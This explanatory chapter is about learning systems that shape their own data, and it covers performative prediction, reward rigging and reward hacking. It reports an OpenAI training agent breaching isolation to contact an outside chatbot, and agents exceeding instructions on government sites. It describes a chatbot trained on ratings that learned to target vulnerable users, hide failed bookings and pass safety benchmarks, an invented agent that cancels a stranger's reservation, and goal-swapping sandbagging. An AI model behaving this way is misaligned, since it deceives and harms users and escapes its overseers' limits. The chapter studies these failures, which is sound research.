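Training in a simulator protects outsiders only if the simulator is isolated from outside systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September 2026, an OpenAI agent system in training reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot, although its environment was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

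Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. During the summer, OpenAI agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. Condon does not link these incidents to a training run, so only the chatbot incident is clear evidence about harm during training.

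The baseline for that incident is that the other company's chatbot would have received no messages from the agent if the training environment had worked as intended. The causal claim rests on OpenAI's own account, which OpenAI had little reason to invent. It is less clear whether training had rewarded the agent's behaviour or the agent did it only once. The contact seems to have done little damage, but the company that ran the chatbot had not agreed to help train someone else's model.

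OpenAI's agents had also affected other outsiders. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That figure comes from a broad review of its models' activity, so it does not measure the effects of this training run alone.

OpenAI has since resumed training its most advanced models without internet access. Lyft and Cursor could not isolate their learning systems this way, because those systems learn from real trips and real programmers.

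## What happens when a system influences the people and data it learns from?

A system that learns from the people it affects is part of a feedback loop, as when the dispatcher's late meals drove away customers on the edge of town. The loop may or may not settle down, and even if it does, the result may not be good. In some set-ups, the system can also earn more reward by changing its users than by serving them.

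### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z;θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

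PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Companies rarely know how D depends on θ, so they usually just retrain. At each round they choose the parameters that would have done best on the data from the last version:

θ_new = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_old).

A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

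ε < γ/β.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, which limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the loss's *strong convexity*, a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
- β is the loss's *smoothness*, a limit on how quickly its slope can change as the data or the parameters change.

Suppose an update moves the parameters by one unit. The data then move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, each update is smaller than the one before, and the updates shrink towards zero.

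Perdomo and colleagues give a one-variable example that applies to the food-delivery company. Suppose the company forecasts a district's daily orders and stations enough couriers there to meet the forecast. Without those couriers, the district would place 100 orders a day. Faster service attracts more orders, so a forecast of θ leads to 100 + εθ orders. Each night the company replaces its forecast with the number of orders it received. With squared error as the loss, γ equals β, so the forecasts converge if ε is below 1.

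| Round | Forecast with ε = 0.5 | Forecast with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 175 | 700 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 1,500 |
| Eventually | 200 | No limit |

In the first case, the forecast approaches 200, which is stable because a forecast of 200 brings exactly 200 orders. In the second case, every increase in the forecast raises orders by twice as much, so the forecast would keep rising until the district ran out of customers.

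Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains its credit model while applicants adjust what they can, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A slower method, which takes one small step per round, settled at low sensitivities even though none of the values tested met the theory's limit for it. A system may therefore settle even when it doesn't meet the conditions that guarantee it will.

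The original theorem doesn't cover most large neural networks because their loss isn't strongly convex. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), researchers have since extended the convergence result to neural networks and proposed a version of retraining that prevents large jumps between rounds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), whose result is closer to live learning, proves that any online algorithm converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

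A developer must still know ε to rely on the original condition. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats estimating ε from data as a key step, and notes that the same loop arises when language models learn from data that earlier versions shaped. The basic theory also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when a company deploys it. The dispatcher breaks this assumption, because the customers who left over the summer would not all come back if the company restored January's policy in September.

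### Why a stable point can be a bad one

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which retraining converges smoothly to the worst possible model. Their formula can describe the dispatcher's service to the edge of town. Let θ be the level of service, from 0 for none to 1 for full, and let demand be 0.8θ, because people order more when the service is good. Suppose the company earns

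θ × demand − θ²/2,

where the second term is the cost of couriers. For any fixed demand, the best level of service is equal to that demand.

At full service, demand is 0.8 and the company earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The dispatcher is retrained on this demand and cuts service to 0.8, which would raise earnings to 0.32 on the existing data. But demand then falls to 0.64, and earnings drop to 0.19. The next update cuts service to 0.64, and further updates move it towards zero, where there are no couriers, orders or earnings. Zero is the only stable point and also the least profitable level of service. The system meets the condition for convergence because its sensitivity, 0.8, is below γ/β, which is 1, and every update was the right response to the data available at the time.

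Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models lie close to the models with the lowest performative risk when the data respond weakly enough to the model. Miller and colleagues argue that the distance this theorem allows can be too large to be informative. In the example, it allows a distance of up to 1.6, although service can vary only between 0 and 1.

The company may not discover the problem from its remaining customers. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app that learns from its current users but must also work for future ones. In the worst case, current users behave as the app predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks accurate in its own records. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. Earlier studies cited in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*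 (2026) found that fresh data can stabilize a retraining loop, but stability would not help the customers in this example.

Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk. A company that knew demand followed service would then maintain full service at the edge of town. However, performative risk measures the company's loss, and a forecaster can lower its loss by making people more predictable.

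A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a customer belongs to a group that tends to reorder, and a confident forecast makes reordering more likely, perhaps because the company sends reminders to its likeliest customers. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast, where an honest forecaster would stop, is 75%, and 75% of the group do reorder. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is an exaggerated 83%, although only 77% then reorder. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the higher forecast makes reordering more certain and therefore easier to predict.

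### When does a learner gain by changing its users?

A recommender that earns reward for predicting clicks can improve by learning what its users like, or by changing who its users are and what they like until their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

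An incentive to cause a shift exists whenever the shift would raise the learner's score. It is *hidden* if it does not affect the learner's behavior. For instance, a recommender trained only on whether each article gets a click does not learn how today's article affects next month's audience. The incentive can stay hidden for years, then start to affect behavior when engineers change the training method, even if they don't change the reward.

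Krueger and colleagues devised two small tests for this. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the smallest average error at that step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error at this step, on average, and removes 1 from the error at the next. A program meant only to predict should ignore that later reduction and predict zero.

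The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The researchers set the program to optimize only for its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. Cooperation is unwanted here because it stands for changing the environment now to gain reward later, such as by cultivating an audience that is easy to predict.

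With ordinary training, the programs passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune a learning program. It trains many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, the programs often failed the tests. Each copy's training still ignored future rewards, but selection compared results from later steps, which included the benefits of earlier cooperation. Copies that happened to cooperate therefore scored well and were duplicated.

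Selection revealed the incentive even when it took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a copy that is cooperating now probably also cooperated just before, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Q-learning, the method used in the pricing experiments, failed for a similar reason without any selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which loses 0.5. Cooperation therefore looked no worse than defection, although it always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5.

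The researchers also built a simulated news service, in which showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Recommenders trained this way had caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones, but only above 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker recommenders hadn't learned to respond to the incentive.

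Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner invests in an audience, the next learner gets the benefit. This reduced failures in both small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations that still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news service, which was the more realistic setting.

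These are all toy environments, and the researchers built drift into the news service, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase drift. But a company can create the same kind of selection by hand. If it runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it favors versions that changed their audience in ways that raised engagement. An engineer could check the training code, find that it optimizes only for the next click, and miss this incentive.

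### Training on users' ratings

A system rewarded by users' ratings can raise its reward by influencing those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to do this. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then used KTO, the method from the feedback-poisoning experiment, to train the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and the new version talked to users in the next round.

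Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users in most settings. It was not realistic enough in one setting, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations.

| Setting | What brought good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Users discuss a harmful urge, such as a return to drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
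| Users want a booking, but the booking tool fails out of their sight | Good news, or no mention of the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk users out of booking |
| Users are unsure whether to take a risk, such as skipping medicine | A good mood after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
| Users ask about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

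Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether a little heroin would help him through a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot told him it was a great idea. Before training, the chatbot had behaved properly except for some lapses when giving advice about risks. KTO has no special method for seeking out new behaviour, but chance variation in the chatbot's answers was enough for the harmful behaviour to emerge.

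These results assume that every user rewards harmful answers, which seems unlikely among people discussing an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with a mix of users. Only some were *gameable*, meaning that they might give harmful answers good ratings, while the others gave good ratings for sound advice. The chatbot also received a short memory of each user's history, which contained clues to the user's character.

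Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to treat them differently from other users. In one example, a restaurant worker called Mateo had lost his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot received identical messages from two versions of Mateo, one described in its memory as independent and the other as gullible. It praised the independent Mateo for facing his anger and offered to help him find its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

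The chatbot gets the most reward by telling the groups apart, because encouraging everyone would lose the good ratings of the other 98%. In follow-up tests with equal groups, it could do this using arbitrary traits, small differences in the opening message, or the user's second message, although it sometimes made more mistakes.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If the chatbot behaves badly with all of the gameable 2% and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see two bad ones on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training on three public tests, two of sycophancy and one of toxic language. These tests contain none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

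Williams and colleagues also let their trained models reason privately before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it contained arguments that the rewarded action was right. A developer who searched the reasoning for explicit plans to deceive would have missed most of these cases.

### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the public test results. On one sycophancy test, where lower is better, the chatbot from the first setting scored 0.06 after training with safety data, down from 0.14 before any of this training. A developer who relied on that score would have concluded that a harmful chatbot was safer than the original.

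The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a list of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and using two good versions together did not give the benefits of both.

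In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. In one case, a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles, and the booking tool returned an error. Without the filter, the trained chatbot invented dates and a price. With it, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The advice sounds considerate, as Composer's clarifying questions did, but the user never learns that the tool failed. Bad advice like this may never be noticed, whereas a traveller discovers a false booking on arriving at the hotel.

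The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and risk settings, GPT-4o-mini often did not detect the subtler manipulation. In the other two settings, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that passed. A stricter filter might remove these too, but it would also discard more data, and the existing one already rejected a large share of conversations in most settings.

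### How much can simulated users show?

The 2% figure describes the simulation, not how many real people are gameable. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and decided that users who took a risk would have a good experience. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist and the chatbot can recognise them. Real ratings, such as Meta's hearts, are also scarcer and messier than those of the simulated users, who rated conversations in every round.

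It is still plausible that some real users are gameable. Williams and colleagues point out that people like answers that support their views, rate answers before the consequences arrive, and cannot see a failed tool call. Failed tool calls are equally invisible to all users, so the booking result does not depend on a vulnerable minority. The GPT-4o update also suggests that a signal from users' votes can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, though it does not suggest that the signal leads to targeting.

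Experiments with people could provide the missing evidence on whether the tactics work on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied participants in the United States, Britain and India who discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI system. It measured how often the system used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or made different choices with something real at stake. To test Williams and colleagues' claim fully, however, researchers would have to train a chatbot on the ratings of vulnerable people and let it harm some of them. Avoiding that harm is a good reason to use simulated users despite their limits.

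### The same loop with fixed weights

A model's outputs can feed back into its own inputs even if nobody updates its weights. Suppose a company asks a frozen language model to increase engagement by writing a social media post every hour, and shows it how many people shared each earlier post. The model writes several drafts and keeps the one most like the posts that were shared most. If angry posts get more shares, the next post will be a little angrier. By the end of the week the account may be insulting people, which the company didn't ask for.

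Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*, because the improvement comes from the text the model reads rather than from training. The same thing can happen within a single task. Suppose an agent has to book a table at a full restaurant, and the booking system returns an error. The agent tries another time, then another branch, then finds that it has permission to cancel other people's reservations. It cancels one and takes the table, so the task succeeds but a stranger loses their booking. The agent used each error message to rule out an approach, until it reached one that nobody had thought to forbid.

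These examples are invented, so they show how the loop works, not how often it occurs. Ordinary tests that cover only one post, or use tools that never fail, can miss the problem because they leave out the feedback that causes it. Restarting the agent with an empty history removes what it has picked up, which is much easier than undoing a change to its weights. But an agent with lasting memory may carry the angry style or the cancellation trick into its next task.

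### Learning the goal while pursuing it

In all these cases the designers chose the reward, even if users supplied the ratings. A more ambitious system would learn its reward from people while pursuing it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that such a system may steer the learning process towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor, which is harder, is worth 1. The kind of learning this represents depends on the parents' answers.

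| What the parents would say | Type of learning | Effect of the child's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, which the child doesn't yet know | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Banker or doctor, each with a 50% chance and independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides whose answer counts, but not the average result |
| The mother always says banker, the father always says doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

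A learning process is *riggable* if the system's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the middle row of the table shows.

The middle type can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is then supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

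Riggable learning can make a system act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's 10 minus 1 is 9, while asking the father leads to a doctor's 1. Yet asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the reward functions in any riggable process can be relabeled so that the best policy is certain to give up reward under all of them.

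In a simulation of the example on a small grid, a program could walk to a parent, some money or a stethoscope. Each step lowered its score by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said doctor, and the program had enough information to predict this. Unless it asked a parent, it gave each career half weight, so by its own scoring, collecting the money earned 4.9. It therefore avoided both parents and took the money. Under the correct goal, it scored −0.1, while a program that accepted the predictable answer scored 0.9.

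That better program used a *counterfactual* rule, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a system that has to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The system can write the reward itself. But if it has to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own note doesn't show what that person would have written.

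Fixing the learning process in advance protects the goal from the system, but it also makes the goal hard for owners to correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs. To avoid this, designers have to define rigorously in advance how the system will learn its goal, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But Behdin and colleagues want systems to keep learning partly because owners revise their priorities after release.

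The proofs assume a system that plans ahead and can predict how its actions affect what it will learn. A simpler learner may not find the opportunity, as the ordinary programs in Krueger and colleagues' tests did not. But it can still end up with a rigged goal by trial and error. Suppose the food-delivery company surveys customers every month and resets the dispatcher's reward to match their answers. If people who care about speed leave after a few late meals, the next survey will put less weight on speed. The updated reward will reflect that change without correcting it, and the dispatcher will have an easier job.

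The company could instead base the reward on a survey from before the dispatcher started, or on what customers would say now if it had never run. The dispatcher could not influence either, but each has the same drawback as the matching baseline for side effects. The survey goes out of date, and the company cannot observe what customers would say now if the dispatcher had never run.

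## Why is a complete set of constraints so hard to write?

The food-delivery company could answer each of the dispatcher's faults with another rule, such as a charge for cancellations, a cap on orders per trip or a minimum level of service at the edge of town. With a complete set of rules, the dispatcher could keep learning without finding new ways to do harm. Researchers have given several reasons to doubt that anyone can write such a set. Some are proofs, which hold only under their assumptions. Others show that a complete set would take a great deal of resources to write, which leaves open how much a careful designer could achieve.

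### Contracts have gaps too

A *complete contingent contract* specifies what someone will receive for every possible action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to such a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write a complete contract. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Most of the reasons for these gaps also apply to the dispatcher.

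| Why contracts have gaps | A similar gap in the dispatcher's reward |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The engineers never imagined cancelling an order to avoid a late one |
| Some terms cost more to write than they are worth | A rule for marathon days would take a week to write and apply once a year |
| A court could not verify the facts | The company has no record of which couriers ran red lights |
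| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The company plans to adjust the reward after launch |

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of relevant circumstances. If 20 yes-or-no circumstances matter to a delivery, such as whether it is snowing or the customer is ill, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. A manager who decided one case a minute, day and night, would need two years. In practice she would write general rules that each cover thousands of cases, but general rules have exceptions. For example, a rule against breaking vases is wrong if the robot is delivering equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but right again if the vase is sacred to those patients and they believe that breaking it would harm their recovery.

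People can work under incomplete contracts because the law, reputation and conscience fill the gaps. A removal worker paid by the box walks around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. If the worker broke it, a court might make them pay for the damage, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers call these unwritten obligations *implied terms*. A reward function has no implied terms, so a robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it moves has no reason to avoid the vase.

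Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need a way for AI systems to consult human norms outside the reward. Language models have since become able to explain why a guest shouldn't break a host's vase, which removes part of the difficulty. But the norm also has to affect what the system learns to do. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage drug use despite its earlier safety training.

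Economists also have a partial remedy for work that is only partly measurable, which is to weaken the incentive on the easily measured part. Paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores gives them less reason to neglect creative problem-solving. With a learning system like the dispatcher, halving every number in the reward would change nothing, because the same policy would still score highest. The company would have to reduce the weight on punctuality relative to something else, such as an imperfect measure of road safety.

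Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. Their argument strongly supports "routine", but it doesn't prove that specifying a reward correctly is impossible. It describes limits on foresight, money and measurement, which restrict the designer of a thermostat much less than the designer of a system that manages a city's deliveries.

### What happens to the things a reward omits

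An omission might seem harmless if the reward covers most of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that it can be very costly if a system optimises the incomplete reward for long enough. They assume the following:

- People value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
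- The reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it never changes.
- The system goes on until the reward is as high as it can be, or keeps rising without limit.

If such a system reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could still reduce it and use the freed resources to earn more reward.

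Suppose the food-delivery company has 20 couriers to divide between the centre and the edge of town. Its reward counts only orders from the centre, where the company ran its tests. Doubling the couriers in either district is worth one point to the company. With x couriers in the centre and y at the edge, the true value is therefore log₂x + log₂y, while the reward is log₂x. The company starts with too few couriers in the centre.

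| Couriers in the centre | Couriers at the edge | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 2.58 | 6.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 14 | 6 | 3.81 | 6.39 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 19.9 | 0.1 | 4.31 | 0.99 |

The first four moves help because the centre was short of couriers. After that, the true value falls while the reward keeps rising, so the company would not see the turning point in its training data. Moving the nineteenth courier to the centre adds 0.08 to the reward and subtracts 0.92 from the true value. In the last row, the edge of town has one courier for a tenth of the time, and the true value would keep falling without limit as that share approached zero.

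Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when such a loss is certain. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the city required at least five couriers at the edge, the dispatcher would stop at 15 and 5, with a true value of 6.23, only slightly worse than at the start.

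Their example is a recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community, which all compete for users' limited attention. The designers can include only two of the four in the reward. Whichever two they pick, fully optimising that reward eventually leaves them worse off than when they started.

This impossibility result holds for a fixed, incomplete reward under full optimisation. But it assumes that the designers cannot list everything they value, a claim that the comparison with contracts supports but does not prove. A real system may also stop improving long before it reaches the bottom of the table, especially if it can still find savings, such as shorter routes, that help both districts.

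### Changing the reward along the way

Companies revise their rewards, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider designers who can replace the reward at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before anyone could react. The only policy guaranteed to avoid a loss in that case is to switch the system off immediately.

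The result is better if the system puts all the resources it takes from omitted attributes into rewarded ones. The designers should then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, where a little more of the shared resource would currently add the most true value. With 6 couriers in the centre and 14 at the edge, moving one to the centre gains 0.22 there and loses 0.11 at the edge, so the company should reward the centre for now. At 10 each, the sensitivities are equal and the company should stop moving couriers.

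A company that checked after every move would stop with a true value of 6.64, whereas checking after every twelve moves would reveal 18 couriers in the centre and a true value of 5.17. The guarantee therefore requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and to leave them free to change its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers can even reach the best possible outcome if each new reward covers the most and least sensitive attributes and the system holds everything else constant. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a system hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

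The designers also have to know the sensitivities, and they may have left an attribute out because they couldn't measure it. The dispatcher's log, for example, has no data on what people at the edge of town lose when their last courier leaves. Frequent revision therefore gets around the theorem only if the company collects information that its reward doesn't use.

### Rewards that are safe to raise by any route

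Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy can be safe however a system goes about raising it. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises one reward can never lower the other.

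Some unhackable pairs are easy to find. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy can also be safe if it ignores small differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

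This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most learning systems have *stochastic policies*, which choose each action with some probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A system learns nothing from a constant reward, and a reward that ranks every policy correctly is a complete statement of the true objective.

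The dispatcher shows why probabilities matter. Suppose it has three ways to treat an order.

| Treatment | Value to the customer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A courier carries it alone and arrives on time | 10 | 10 |
| A courier carries it with another order and arrives late | 8 | 0 |
| The dispatcher cancels it | 0 | 0 |

If the dispatcher has to treat all orders alike, the reward is safe because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, even though it scores a late meal the same as no meal. Suppose instead that the dispatcher can deliver half the orders alone and cancel the rest. This averages 5 for customers and 5 in reward, whereas delivering everything late averages 8 for customers and 0 in reward. Cancelling half the orders therefore earns more reward than delivering them all late, although it is worse for customers.

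The general proof rests on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If these frequencies are plotted as coordinates, each expected reward rises steadily in one direction. Unless the two rewards rise in the same direction, or one is constant, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Such a change is always possible because a stochastic policy can be adjusted slightly in any direction. The same holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because they also leave room for small changes.

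A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so exceptions are possible. Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. The original claim fails for exactly two policies, for example, because any reward that distinguishes them ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

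The theorem also applies to penalties, because a reward minus a penalty is still a reward. However many penalties the company adds, the result will either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or be hackable by some policy. A hard limit, by contrast, removes policies instead of changing their scores. If the dispatcher cannot cancel, only the first two treatments remain. Every extra order that travels alone then raises both the reward and the value to customers, so the same faulty reward is now safe.

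### From hackable to hacked

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. For example, if the company has plenty of couriers, the dispatcher gets the most reward by sending each order separately, which is also best for customers.

The outcome changes if there is only one trip for every two orders, and each trip can carry either one order on time or two late. If the dispatcher carries everything late, it averages 8 for customers and 0 in reward. If it delivers half the orders on time and cancels the rest, it averages 5 for customers and 5 in reward. The second option now earns more reward but is worse for customers. A company could therefore test the reward in a month with plenty of couriers, find nothing wrong, and run into trouble when some of them quit.

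The definition is also very strict, because it counts disagreements about policies that no training run would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. Their proof covers small environments with a finite number of states and assumes that the system can adjust its behaviour in each state separately. A real network uses the same weights in many situations, so it may not be able to make every small change to its policy. Exceptions are therefore possible, but this gives no reason to expect any particular reward to be one.

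The theorem rules out a general guarantee, so no one can certify an incomplete reward once and then let a system raise it by any route. A narrower guarantee may still be possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a proxy from feedback, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired reward is unhackable for a set of just two policies, the one the method produces and a reference policy. This is enough to compare a new policy with a trusted one. But a system that learns every night produces a new policy each time, so its owner would need a new guarantee every night.

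A small error in a reward can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which the reward is correct except that it gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate step. A courier's pay could have the same flaw. A completed delivery might earn 100 but take 50 minutes, an average of 2 a minute. If the company also pays 5 for each minute at a restaurant, because deliveries start there, the courier earns the most by waiting at the restaurant forever, even though the mistaken payment is only a twentieth of the payment for a delivery. One example cannot show how often small errors have such large effects.

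### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Designers can test a constraint only against the strategies a system has at the time. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when systems become more capable while the faulty reward stays the same. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many weights as the smallest.

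Training on five of the nine rewards produced policies that did badly on the true objective. In four of those cases, once the networks reached a certain size, they suddenly switched to a different kind of behaviour that earned more reward but served the true objective much worse. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

In one traffic task, the true objective was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, which briefly slowed the others. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and stay there. Suppose there are 20 cars, and all of them travel at 80 km/h if one merges. If that car stops instead, the other 19 can travel at 90 km/h, and the average is (19 × 90 + 0)/20 = 85.5 km/h. The reward rises even though the stopped car never finishes its journey. Someone who had tested only the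 smaller networks would have seen the car merge every time and had no reason to write a rule against stopping on the slip road.

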